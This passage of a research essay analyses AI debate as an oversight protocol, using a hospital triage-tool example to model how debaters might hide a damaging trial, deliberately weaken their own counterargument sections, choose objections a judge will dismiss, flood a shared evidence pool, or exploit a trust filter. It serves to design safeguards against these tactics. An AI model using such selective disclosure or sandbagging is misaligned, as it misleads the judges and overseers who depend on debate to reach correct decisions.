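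AI debate needs such a section because honest debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues often failed to use important evidence. A protocol could require the section only where test runs show that opponents miss a lot. But the formula assumes that *c* stays the same whoever the opponent is. Left to itself, a debater that wants to win has reason to name the trial when it expects the opponent to raise it anyway, and to leave it out when it expects the opponent to miss it, which is when disclosure would be most useful.

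### Why debaters may welcome an easy objection

Trial lawyers who volunteer bad facts call it "drawing the sting", and research on persuasion partly supports them. Researchers distinguish one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, from two-sided messages, which mention them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises a 1999 meta-analysis by O'Keefe, which separated two-sided messages that rebut the objection from those that only mention it:

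| Type of two-sided message | Studies | Average effect on persuasion, compared with ignoring the objection (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the objection and rebuts it | 42 | +0.08 |
| Mentions the objection without rebutting it | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.08 is the difference between persuading 54% of an audience and persuading 46%, and a correlation of −0.05 corresponds to 47.5% against 52.5%. Outside advertising, messages that rebutted objections also earned their speakers more credibility. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found the same order across 17 messages, with rebutting an objection the most persuasive, ignoring it next and mentioning it without a rebuttal the least.

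Debate differs from these studies because an opponent can answer the rebuttal. An average advantage this small could also disappear or reverse on a particular topic. Still, the results show the main problem with letting debaters reply to their own sections. Debaters benefit from objections they can answer, and the rule lets them choose which objection to raise. Stanchi similarly advises human advocates that they should generally volunteer bad information early and confront it in depth, but may do better to stay silent when their rebuttal is weak.

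A debater that followed this advice while arguing for adopting the tool now would write about the retrained version, conceding that a better tool is coming and replying that the hospital can install the update when it arrives. It would never mention the trial. To the board member, the debater would appear to have been frank about its weakest point.

Suppose this impression of candour raises her support from 70% to 74%. Disclosing the trial would still bring it down to 45%, so the rule increases the gain from hiding the trial from 25 percentage points to 29. By the earlier formula, the threat of an automatic loss now deters the omission only if the probability of exposure is above 39%, up from just under 36%. The probability in the hospital example was 36%, so the threat no longer works there.

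An easy objection could also weaken the opponent's reply. Some trial lawyers cite inoculation theory, the idea that an audience becomes resistant to an argument if it hears a rebuttal in advance. The debater could write that early users reported occasional ranking errors, as they do with any new system, and that training fixed most of them. When the opponent then produces the trial, the board member may think she has already heard about that problem. If this cut *j* from 0.8 to 0.6, the probability of exposure would fall from 0.36 to 0.27.

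Banning the reply stops a debater from using the objection as a platform, and judging by the −0.05, a bare admission seems to hurt the debater slightly. But that gives it even more reason to pick the mildest objection it can find. The admission also hurts an honest debater, which cannot explain why its answer survives the objection.

### Committing to the section before openings

One remedy is to have debaters submit their sections before they exchange openings. A second judge then compares each section with what the opponent argues. If the debater who favors adopting now named the retrained version as the strongest objection, but the opponent leads with the trial, the mismatch suggests that the section was weak, and the debater can be penalized.

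The debater can try to cover every objection at once. A sentence saying that the tool may make serious mistakes with some patients would fit almost any safety argument, so the rule should require a specific finding. It should also limit the number of findings. Otherwise, the debater could list all five reasons for waiting in a line each and leave the board member to guess which one matters.

A more serious problem is that a score for matching rewards the debater for predicting its opponent. If it expects the opponent to lead with the retrained version half the time and with the trial 45% of the time, it should name the retrained version, even though it considers the trial more damaging. If the opponent has overlooked the trial, a debater that discloses it is penalized for a mismatch, even though disclosing it was the most useful thing the debater could have done. The second judge could prevent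 this by accepting any item at least as damaging as the opponent's argument.

Opponents can also exploit the comparison. An opponent could make a good section look evasive by opening with an obscure point and saving the trial for its second speech. Comparing the section with the whole debate instead of just the opening would prevent this.

### Letting the opponent replace the section

Another remedy is to let the opponent replace the section with one of its own, in the same number of words. The debater arguing for adopting now would then gain little by writing about the retrained version, because a competent opponent would replace that section with one about the trial. To keep control of the wording, the debater has to write a section that the opponent would not want to replace.

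If an opponent can replace a debater's case against itself without penalty, it will always do so to gain extra space to argue, and the section will become another speech for the opponent. Making the opponent give up words elsewhere would limit this, but the opponent might then leave a mediocre section in place to save space.

Replacement also brings back the weakness the section was supposed to avoid. An opponent can only write about what it has found, so both *a* and *s* matter again. If the opponent missed the trial, the easy objection stays in place. The board member may even take the unchanged section as agreement between the two sides that nothing worse exists, leaving her more misled than if there were no section.

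To catch omissions the opponent has missed, the protocol needs a comparison that doesn't depend on the opponent. It could give the same file to ten copies of the debater's model, assign none of them a side, and ask each for the strongest reason not to adopt the tool now. If nine mention the trial and the debater's section doesn't, the second judge has good reason to ask why. This works only while the copies have no incentive to protect the debater. If training changes the model used for both the debater and the copies, the copies might also learn to play down damaging evidence.

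### Whether models can argue against their own answer

All of this assumes that a model can write a strong case against the answer it is defending. The closest evidence comes from 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views on 300 subjective questions. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer after a rewording. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one, and a weaker model judged the debates.

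All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model without knowing the model's beliefs, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to include more evidence and examples. The models could evidently write a respectable case against their own views, but a grader that scored counterargument sections for clarity and relevance might give a high score to one that would barely persuade a judge.

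The difference in persuasiveness could make the rule more effective, because the counterargument section would hurt a debater more when it is defending an answer it thinks is wrong. Suppose a model believes the hospital should wait but has to argue for adopting now. Its counterargument section states what it believes, and may be its most persuasive passage. A model that believes in adopting now has to argue against its beliefs in that section, and will probably do so less convincingly.

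That inference is shaky, partly because the judge may have shared the models' beliefs. When the models wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior views played a substantial part, and they call their measure of the models' beliefs relatively weak. The models also wrote each speech to win, and nobody asked them to argue against the answer that would earn them a reward. A debater trained to win has a reason to write the case against itself badly, and a deliberately weak case looks just like one from a model that couldn't do better.

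The experiments also show how a debater might choose its objection. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's view and asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched without a description. A debater that knows the board member worries mainly about overcrowding could use the same skill to pick an objection to its own case that she will dismiss.

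### Considerations that appear in no document

Some of the best objections to adopting the tool are not in the hospital's file. Nurses who rely on it may lose practice at ranking patients themselves, so after two years the hospital could not easily stop using it. The board may also think a person should answer for the decision to make a sick patient wait. Neither objection is a finding someone could look up, but either could change a board member's mind.

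If a consideration appears in none of the documents, neither a quotation check nor a search of the file will find it, however many documents the debaters share. A penalty for omitting it can apply only after the opponent has thought of it. Of the four rules, only the counterargument section directly requires a debater to come up with the consideration. This matters most on questions of value, because no new document would settle them.

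The section may even bring out points that neither side wants to raise, such as the option of hiring six triage nurses instead. The debater arguing for adopting now might choose this as its serious objection, because it counts against adopting now without giving the board member a reason to wait. The habit of choosing the least damaging objection would then work in her favour.

Which objection is strongest also depends on the judge's priorities. For a board member who cares more about overcrowding than about missed emergencies, the nurses' loss of practice might be a stronger objection than the sepsis trial. The protocol could give the debaters the judge's priorities so that they can identify the objection that matters most to that judge, but they would then also know which objections are safe to concede.

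Two debaters can also miss the same consideration. When Carro and colleagues grouped their questions by the moral rules in conflict, they found that the models consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If the hospital had promised its nurses a say before any change to triage, debaters with that ranking might both give the promise little weight and leave it out of their sections. Asking more copies of the same model wouldn't help. The hospital could ask a few nurses and former patients the same question and give their answers to the board member alongside the debaters' sections.

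## Giving both debaters the same pool of evidence

Both debaters can search a shared evidence pool, and in some designs the judge can too. Sharing the pool can stop a debater from winning by being the only one with access to a damaging report, but it can't supply considerations that none of the documents mention.

In the hospital example *a*, the probability that the opponent has the missing item, was 0.9, and a pool that certainly contains the sepsis trial raises it to 1. If nothing else changes, an attempt to hide the trial turns out as follows:

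| What happens to the omitted trial | Without a pool | With a pool |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent never had it | 10% | 0% |
| The opponent had it but didn't mention it | 45% | 50% |
| The opponent mentioned it but the board member didn't grasp its importance | 9% | 10% |
| The opponent exposed the omission | 36% | 40% |

With a shared pool, omitted evidence is available to both debaters, but it can still go unselected. The omission escapes exposure 60% of the time, mostly because the opponent never brings up the trial. Still, the four-point increase in the chance of exposure makes penalties more workable. To deter the omission, the verdict now has to cut the board member's support to 7.5% after exposure, instead of to about 0.5%.

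In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how HerO, a leading single-model fact-checking system, rejected the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. HerO relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although its search had also returned a newer source that gave 52%.

### What each debater has to deposit

Suppose that the hospital file doesn't exist yet and each debater does its own research. The debater for adopting now finds both the 18-minute cut in waiting times and the sepsis trial. Whether the trial reaches the pool depends on who fills it and what they must put in:

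| Rule for filling the pool | When the trial gets in |
|---|---|
| Debaters deposit only what they cite | Only if the waiting side finds it independently and cites it |
| Debaters deposit everything they find | Whenever either debater finds it and obeys the rule |
| A neutral searcher fills the pool | Whenever the searcher's queries turn it up |

If the waiting side would find the trial on its own 40% of the time, the probability of exposure is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16 when debaters deposit only the evidence they cite. It rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 when they deposit everything, because the adopting side has to hand over the report it would rather hide.

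But the stricter rule gives debaters a reason not to search. A debater that suspects a search for "sepsis" will turn up evidence against its side can avoid the duty by never running the search. The opponent can still run it but may not think of it.

Logging makes either rule easier to enforce. If debaters can reach sources only through a search tool, the tool can add every document a debater opens to the shared pool, so nobody has to trust the debater to do it. The log can't show what a model remembers from training, so a debater that already knew about the trial could leave it out without opening the trial's report.

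### What American courts make parties hand over

American federal courts have used versions of both deposit rules in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties obtain evidence from each other before trial. From 1993, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required each side to identify potentially relevant witnesses and documents without waiting for a request. According to the drafting committee's notes, this duty applied whether or not the evidence supported the party's case, although a party could describe its documents instead of producing them.

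Marcus (2001), the committee's special reporter at the time, writes in *The 2000 Amendments to the Discovery Rules* that the duty to volunteer harmful information particularly antagonised a significant part of the legal profession. Districts could opt out, and practice varied widely. Since December 2000, the duty has covered only witnesses and documents that a party may use to support its own claims or defences.

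In the earlier example of the patient with sepsis who sues the hospital, the hospital holds the report of the sepsis trial and a survey in which nurses praise the tool. Rule 26(a)(1), in the current *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires the hospital to disclose the survey if it may use it in its defence, but doesn't require it to volunteer the trial report.

The patient's lawyer must request the trial report under Rule 34, describing the documents she wants with "reasonable particularity". She doesn't need to know that the report exists, since a request for every test of the tool on patients with sepsis would cover it. If the hospital objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. If it claims that a document is privileged, it must describe the document well enough for her to assess the claim. These duties force the hospital to make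 statements that may later turn out to be false, much as a judge's question can make a debater deny something they would otherwise have left out.

Rule 37(c)(1) enforces the initial duty. A party that fails to disclose something it should have disclosed can't use it at a hearing or trial, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless. If the hospital produces the nurses' survey for the first time in court, it will probably lose the survey. But a ban on using the sepsis trial wouldn't hurt the hospital, which never wanted to use it, so the penalty *F* in the earlier formula is zero for the omission that matters most.

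Courts therefore need other powers for evidence that would hurt the party holding it. A judge can order the hospital to produce the report and, if it disobeys, treat the disputed facts as established against it. The judge may also tell the jury when a party has failed to disclose evidence or correct an incomplete answer. This can hurt even a party that had no use for the evidence.

A rule that AI debaters must deposit what they cite would have the same strength and weakness. It would bar quotations from undeposited sources, so the opponent could open every source in advance and find any sentence that a quotation cuts off. But it would not make a debater disclose the sepsis trial. For that, the protocol needs something like Rule 34, perhaps a standing request that each debater hand over every test of the tool it has found. The debater's answer could then be checked against the log, whereas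 the patient's lawyer depends heavily on the hospital's search of its own records.

Courts also limit what the other side may see. A party ordinarily can't obtain documents that its opponent prepared for the lawsuit, and if a court orders their disclosure, it must still protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories. An AI protocol could similarly add the documents that debaters open to the shared pool but keep their notes and search queries private, so that neither debater can infer the other's strategy from its searches.

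### A shared pool for models that want to agree

In *Learning to Break*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2023) gave debating models a shared pool of evidence, though for a different purpose. They wanted to help models that knew different things, which sometimes kept wrong answers or abandoned right ones because they lacked the knowledge to judge them. For each question, a program retrieved five passages from Wikipedia and five short descriptions of Google results. Before every speech, each of the two debaters could choose up to three of these ten items. The debate lasted at most three rounds, and a judge model ended it once the debaters agreed.

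With Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an openly available model, the pool raised average scores on five sets of factual questions by 2.7 percentage points when it drew on Wikipedia alone, 6.8 points with Google alone and 8.1 points with both. Letting the debaters choose items from it worked better than giving them everything, especially on questions that required combining several facts.

Agreement between the debaters was a poor sign that their answer was correct, with or without the pool. Averaged over the same question sets, they agreed on 97.9% of questions without the pool and 96.3% with it. They agreed on the correct answer to 57.2% of questions without it and 65.0% with it, so they agreed on a wrong answer to about 41% without it and 31% with it. Readers can't tell from the published averages how often the pool contained the evidence the debaters needed.

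These debaters also had no reason to hide anything. In one example, a debater began with a wrong answer about the band Screaming Trees. Before its next speech, it chose one passage that fitted this answer and another that supported the right one, compared them and changed its answer. A debater rewarded for defending the wrong answer would have reason to leave the second passage in the pool, where its opponent might overlook it.

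He and colleagues come closer to a contest by assigning one model to support a factual claim and another to refute it, and giving both the same set of evidence. A third model, the moderator, decides when to stop the debate and gives the verdict. On 500 claims, their system beat existing methods by 3.0 percentage points with evidence chosen by human fact-checkers and by 1.8 points with automatically retrieved evidence.

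The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing evidence, because the researchers had also trained the moderator on about 3,000 other claims. Before that training, the debaters argued well but the moderator struggled with complex claims. The researchers didn't train the debaters to win, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how a debater trained to win would treat a shared item that hurts its case.

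### Three million cards

Competitive policy debating has a much larger common store of evidence. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which can write every speech for either side of a full policy debate. It searches a fixed collection of more than 3 million "cards" from American school and college tournaments. Each card contains a long quotation with the important words highlighted, a full citation and a short "tag" stating the claim the quotation is meant to support. The system often goes through hundreds of pieces of evidence for one argument.

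DeepDebater won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases, with Google's Gemini as the judge. Five experienced coaches rated how faithfully the tags summarised the cards, giving DeepDebater's tags 4.81 out of 5 and human-written tags 4.05.

Neither result measures whether DeepDebater chose its evidence fairly. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that cherry-picking can produce misleading claims even when they have a factual source, and that nothing in the system guarantees it will use the strongest or most current evidence. A debater could score almost perfectly for faithfulness while leaving the sepsis trial unread among 3 million cards.

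The collection is slanted because debaters selected the text of each card from a longer source to help them win rounds. It also leans towards American sources. The collection ends in 2022, so the system prompts its agents to act as if it were still that year.

A debater can also overstate what a genuine card proves. In a sample debate on whether the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union, the system presents an article as direct proof that the union is necessary, although the article is about the threat organised crime poses to public goods around the world. A common collection helps here because an opponent can read the same card and object, but objecting takes up part of a speech.

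### Flooding the pool

A debater that must deposit everything can still make a document hard to find by adding many others. Suppose the adopting side adds the sepsis trial to the pool along with 199 brochures, press releases and copies of the same waiting-time figures. An opponent that can read only 40 of the 200 documents, picked at random, has a 20% chance of finding the trial. The debater has obeyed the rule, but the probability of exposure falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. A keyword search would do better than random reading if the opponent thinks of the right word.

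Irrelevant evidence does harm even when nobody adds it on purpose. When Wang and colleagues tested medical questions, they replaced Google with a collection of textbooks, and much of the text they retrieved was irrelevant. A single Qwen model answered 65.9% of the questions correctly without the retrieved text and 52.4% with all of it. Two debaters that could choose what to use from the same text reached 70.9%, so being able to select evidence seems to protect a capable model from irrelevant material. In their tests on general questions, versions of the model with 14 billion parameters or fewer gained little from retrieval, probably because they couldn't filter the results. A weak judge might have the same trouble if it had to search the pool.

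Rule 34 partly addresses flooding by requiring a party to produce documents as it ordinarily keeps them, or to organise and label them to match the categories in the request. An AI protocol could similarly require each deposit to carry a label such as "tests on patients", and a neutral model could check the labels and remove duplicates. Capping the number of deposits is riskier, because a debater limited to 20 documents can again leave out the trial.

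### The builder's choices

Whoever builds the pool also selects the evidence, so both debaters can miss the same facts. If the tool's supplier compiled the hospital file, it might leave out the trial. Then *a* is zero for both sides, and even an opponent that always speaks up can't expose the omission. Milgrom and Roberts' case for competition between interested parties doesn't help here, because neither party has the fact.

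Whoever builds the evidence pool can bias it without intending to. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) gave three debating agents a shared memory of facts from long conversations and planted false facts that contradicted true ones. One version of the memory showed the agents only the fact it ranked highest, while the other showed them all the conflicting facts and who had entered each one.

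Showing the conflict raised the agents' average score from 0.116 to 0.456, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. It also reduced the number of successful attacks with planted facts from 22 to 7 out of 122. A pool for the hospital debate should therefore keep both the supplier's claim that the tool is safe and the trial that contradicts it, so that the debaters can argue about them.

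The researchers nearly missed this effect because of a search setting that looked harmless. They had originally capped each search at 40 candidate facts and ranked the candidates without regard to their relevance to the question. At that setting, the search retrieved only 12 of the 51 planted contradictions, so no agent saw the rest, and the measured improvement was only 0.084. Raising the cap to 200 brought in 40 of the 51.

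Khan, Khalid and colleagues also tried to keep false entries out with an automatic filter that scored each new fact for trustworthiness. At first it rejected none of the 122 false facts, and after three repairs it rejected three. The false facts always mentioned people or things already in the memory, while many true answers introduced something new, so the false facts looked more familiar to the filter. With the wider search, the filter made the agents less accurate, largely because it marked existing true facts as out of date. A debater could probably exploit such a filter by wording a misleading deposit like the documents around it.

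Giving the agents the entire conversation produced the most accurate results in these tests. For a file of ten findings, the hospital could do the same and avoid the search settings. That doesn't help if the file is incomplete or runs to thousands of pages.

### Finding what nobody looked for

Suppose the tool ranks patients less accurately when they speak little English, and a small hospital has published figures showing this. If nobody thinks to search for evidence about language, the figures won't enter the pool, even if everyone honestly deposits what they find, and the board member won't learn from the debate that language might matter.

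Searching in different ways can reduce such gaps. *Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which one type of agent retrieves from a collection of documents and another searches the web. The agents can rewrite their queries in every round, and queries that responded to the opponent's argument found more relevant evidence and improved accuracy. The researchers also argue that using different sources reduces shared blind spots. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), which checks the accuracy of long answers, agents can also use search tools before they speak, and the researchers report that these tools contributed to performance.

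Debaters can share a pool without losing this variety. They could keep searching separately during the debate while the tool adds each new document to the pool. Both sides could then use a late discovery, although the debater who didn't find it would need time to read it.

Researchers have tried neutral retrieval more than any other remedy, but mainly with agents that gained nothing from hiding a source. A neutral searcher can still miss documents, though a second neutral search can give a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the first search finds 20 relevant documents, and a second, independent search finds 15, including 10 that the first had found. The first search has apparently caught two thirds of what exists, so there are probably about 30 relevant documents, and neither search found about five of them. If both searchers used the same search engine or similar queries, the true number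 is probably higher, because they would tend to miss the same documents.

Random audits could check whether debaters deposit what they find, though no published debate experiment seems to have tried them. If only a few debates are audited, the penalties must be severe. Hiding the sepsis trial adds 25 percentage points to the adopting side's chance of winning if it succeeds. If an auditor examines one debate in twenty and always catches the omission in those debates, and nothing else exposes it, the penalty must exceed 4.75 times the value of a win to deter it. A penalty that large would have to be subtracted from the training reward. Automatic deposits would make most of these audits unnecessary, so auditors could instead look for documents that never passed through the search tool.

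If the judge could search the pool, she could find evidence that the opponent fails to mention. With the trial in the pool, the opponent mentions it half the time. If the board member would find it herself 30% of the time, whatever the opponent does, the chance that she sees it rises from 50% to 65%. None of the AI systems described here appears to let its judge search the pool. The 30% figure may also be optimistic, because the board member has no particular reason to type "sepsis", and a search for "safety" in a flooded pool might return mostly the supplier's brochures.

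## What a word limit does to each rule

Even if a shared pool holds the whole hospital file, the board member reads only what fits in the debate. Both of the main experiments with stories set tight limits. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation. In their average debate, the judge saw 3.5% of the story, or just under 1,000 characters. Khan and colleagues capped each transcript at 900 words over three rounds. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the two protocols were comparable in length.

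### Why limits exist and what they excuse

Word limits save the judge's time. They also keep the experiment meaningful, because debaters with no limit might reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as they did.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, which is another reason to limit length. In one tournament, debaters wrote about 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and those who wrote more won more often. Revising an argument in response to criticism also tended to lengthen it, so the researchers couldn't tell whether revised arguments won because they were better or just longer. They eventually asked for 100 words per argument and rejected any outside the range of 70 to 150.

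Human judges seem less sensitive to length. Khan and colleagues tested them with arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words. The judges' accuracy in debates with a fixed transcript stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments, including this one. In an earlier survey of 16 judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. The main reason for a tight limit with human judges is therefore to save time.

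A limit also gives every debater an excuse for leaving findings out. If debaters could write as much as they liked, the board member might find silence about the sepsis trial suspicious, but she can infer little from it when each debater has room for only four of the ten findings. Unravelling fails for a similar reason. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) explain in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* that when senders can prove only part of what they know, many partly revealing outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends.

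A word limit doesn't excuse every omission. The sepsis trial would move the board member by 25 percentage points and the nurses' survey by one, so a debater that used 100 words on the survey had room for the trial. Whoever rules on penalties could compare the omitted finding with the weakest finding the debater included, and accept the excuse only if the omitted finding mattered less.

### What a listener can learn from two arguments

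*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out which rules serve a listener best when a debate is too short to cover everything. In its model, five equally important aspects each favour one of two outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that most of them favour. Both debaters know which outcome each aspect favours, but the listener doesn't. The debaters can't lie, and each can raise only aspects that favour its own side.

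The listener has time for only two arguments. With time for three, one debater would be enough, because showing three favourable aspects out of five would prove its case. Each aspect favours one side or the other, which gives 32 possible combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead the listener to the wrong outcome.

Suppose the five aspects of the hospital's decision are waiting times, staffing, cost, patient safety and installation. If only the adopting side speaks and the listener accepts any two favourable aspects, that side wins wrongly in all ten cases where exactly two aspects favour it. The listener can do better by accepting only certain pairs: any two of waiting times, staffing and cost, or patient safety with installation. Any three aspects include such a pair, so a side favoured by a majority of aspects still always wins. A side with only two favourable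 aspects now wins in four of those ten cases.

Letting both sides speak doesn't automatically improve on this. If each debater gives one argument at the same time, the best possible rule still produces five mistakes. If the waiting side replies after hearing the adopting side, the best rule produces three:

| The adopting side argues from | The waiting side wins only if it replies with |
|---|---|
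| Waiting times | Staffing |
| Staffing | Cost or installation |
| Cost | Safety |
| Safety | Staffing or installation |
| Installation | Waiting times or safety |

If the adopting side cites shorter waits, the waiting side has to show that staffing favours waiting. Any other reply, however sound, loses because the listener takes it as an admission that staffing favours adopting. The listener learns from the missing argument without either side using any words on it.

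People seem to draw conclusions from what a reply omits even without a rule. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. The researchers' interpretation was that skipping Wednesday would suggest its report favoured the opponent's channel.

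A rule as intricate as the table's would be hard to use in practice. Glazer and Rubinstein also considered a simpler rule, which sorts the aspects into two groups and requires the reply to come from the same group as the argument. The listener makes seven mistakes under this rule, but only four when a single speaker must show two aspects from the same group. Adding an opponent can therefore make the listener's decisions worse if the rule is too crude. The hospital's findings also differ in importance, and nobody could list every relevant aspect in advance.

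Changing what the debaters may say removes the mistakes altogether. In one variant, the adopting side names three aspects it claims favour adopting, and the waiting side wins by showing that one of them doesn't. Naming the aspects takes few words, and the waiting side has to prove only one point.

In another variant, the adopting side may concede an aspect instead of arguing for one. Under an agreed code, either move counts as a claim about three particular aspects. For example, conceding installation means claiming that safety, waiting times and staffing all favour adopting, and the waiting side wins if it disproves any of these.

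This is probably the closest theoretical equivalent of a counterargument section. The rule could require each section to end with an equally definite claim for the opponent to disprove, such as that no trial in the file counts more heavily against adopting.

### How far people discount selected evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener follows a rule designed in advance. Most judges have to decide for themselves how much to discount evidence that an advocate has chosen. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this in a game with 414 students.

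In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. A yellow urn had the reverse proportions. The sender knew the colour and saw a random sample of balls. The sender could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, and couldn't fake a letter. The sample contained exactly as many balls as the sender could show, or 10, or 50, and the receiver knew which. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this estimate was, whatever the true colour.

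If one ball is drawn at random and it is an A, the urn is 82% likely to be red. But if the sender draws ten balls and shows the best one, it has an A to show 65% of the time even when the urn is yellow, so seeing an A makes red only about 60% likely. With 50 balls, almost every sender has an A to show, so the receiver learns almost nothing from seeing one.

Receivers discounted the evidence, but not enough. In sessions where senders showed one ball, receivers who saw an A put the chance of red at 82% on average when the sample had one ball and 64% when it had 50. Some of the remaining confidence was justified, because not every sender picked its best ball. But receivers in the sessions with 50-ball samples were still more optimistic than the best possible estimates given what senders did, by 10 points when one ball was shown and 12 points when three were.

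When the senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they used 95% to 100% of their allowance, so a rule requiring them to show a full set would have changed very little. Likewise, a debater that hides the sepsis trial will fill its 450 words with something else.

Farina and colleagues measured how much receivers learned by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate, where 1 would mean that the estimates tracked the colour perfectly:

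| Balls in the sample | Correlation when the sender can show one | Correlation when the sender can show three |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the sender can show | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

A larger allowance more than doubled the correlation when senders had ten balls. It didn't help when they had 50, though the small drop in that row isn't statistically significant. By analogy, a somewhat longer debate should help with the hospital's file of ten findings but might do little for a pool of hundreds. Enlarging a shared pool without raising the word limit could make the problem worse, because each debater would then pick its four findings from a larger selection.

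Some senders declined to mislead. In the three-ball sessions with larger samples, 9% to 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. With samples of ten, these senders earned about 32 points per round, while those who simply showed their best balls earned about 60. Training a debater to win would probably remove this restraint. The experiment also had no opponent, so it resembles consultancy more than debate.

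*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a related experiment in which senders were allowed to disclose either one attribute or two. When allowed two, they disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed only one, but receivers didn't become more sceptical. A longer word limit might therefore draw out some damaging evidence at first, but a model trained against a judge who reacted like these receivers would learn that it could omit that evidence without raising suspicion.

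### The four rules on 450 words

These are rough estimates of what the rules would take from each debater's allowance in the hospital debate:

| Rule | What uses the words | Words | Share of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified quotations | Quoting both sentences of the sepsis report | 28 | 6% |
| Citations | Naming a document and page for each of four findings | 20 | 4% |
| Penalties | Exposing one omission with a quotation | 100 | 22% |
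| Penalties | Answering one accusation | 50 | 11% |
| Counterargument section | Writing the section | 75 | 17% |
| Shared evidence pool | Giving an item number for each of four findings | 12 | 3% |

Quotations take few words, and the estimate of 100 words per finding already includes one. Cutting the sepsis report's first sentence before its exception saves only four words, so a debater can hardly blame the word limit for a misleading cut. For the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the overall limit seems to have been tighter than the quotation limit. They used 88% of their total allowance but only 72% of their quotation allowance. Consultants, who had no opponent to answer, used 67% of their total allowance and 80% of their quotation allowance.

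A counterargument section reduces each debater's own case from four findings to three. Its 75 words are enough for the two sentences from the sepsis report and a short explanation. If the adopting side names the trial there, an opponent that would have exposed its omission may save up to 100 words. But if the adopting side names it only half the time, the expected saving is about 50 words, which is less than the section's 75.

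A debater that writes a section, exposes one omission and answers one accusation has 225 words left for its own case, enough for two findings with their citations and item numbers. The omitted finding it exposes also supports its side, so it has three useful findings instead of four. It still has less room to develop its case, and the board member learns more about each side's omissions but less about the decision as a whole.

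### When an opponent lets an omission pass

Exposing the sepsis trial is an easy choice for the waiting side because the trial is also its best argument. For a less damaging finding, the opponent has to consider what else it could do with the words. Let *G* be the number of percentage points by which the omitted finding would move the judge, and let *h* be what the opponent's next-best use of the same words would add. With *j* again the probability that the judge accepts that the item matters, exposure pays only if:

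*jG > h*

Suppose the waiting side would have to give up an argument worth 9 points. The table shows the expected gain from exposing omissions of different sizes, using the earlier values of *j* with and without a quotation check:

| Effect of the omitted finding | Expected gain with a check (*j* = 0.8) | Expected gain without a check (*j* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 20 points | 10 points |
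| 15 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| 10 points | 8 points | 4 points |

With a check, the opponent exposes the omissions worth 25 and 15 points but not the 10-point one, even though that one also meets the materiality threshold. Without a check, it exposes only the largest. In the exposure chain, *s* falls to zero for the omissions the opponent doesn't expose, even though it has noticed and understood them. A debater that can predict this will favour omissions just below the break-even point, and three of those together could mislead the judge more than hiding the trial would.

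A penalty can make smaller omissions worth exposing, but only if the opponent benefits from it. If a successful accusation moved the verdict by a further 10 points, exposing the 10-point omission would bring an expected 16 points. If the developer only subtracts the penalty from the offending debater's training reward, the opponent gets nothing extra for the words it used. Earlier considerations favoured keeping the penalty separate from the verdict, so the developer would also have to increase the opponent's training reward for each omission it exposes.

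False denials use up even more of the opponent's allowance. "Nothing in the file suggests a danger to patients" is nine words long, and refuting it with the trial takes about 100. A debater could make four such denials in under 40 words, and the opponent would need almost its whole allowance to refute them all. Glazer and Rubinstein's variant with three named aspects avoids this because a single refutation decides the debate. In the hospital case, though, that rule would also make an honest debater lose for one careless denial.

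### Ways to make room

Exempting the counterargument sections from the limit would lengthen the transcript from 900 words to 1,050, and neither debater would have to leave out a finding. If the AI judge favours length, the two sections should be equally long. Exempt quotations need their own cap, since a debater could otherwise paste in whole brochures.

A reserved rebuttal would give each debater 100 extra words after the final speeches. Debaters could use these words only to expose an omission, so *h* would be zero and even a small omission would be worth raising. This would help with the 10-point omission, but it would also encourage both debaters to find something to complain about.

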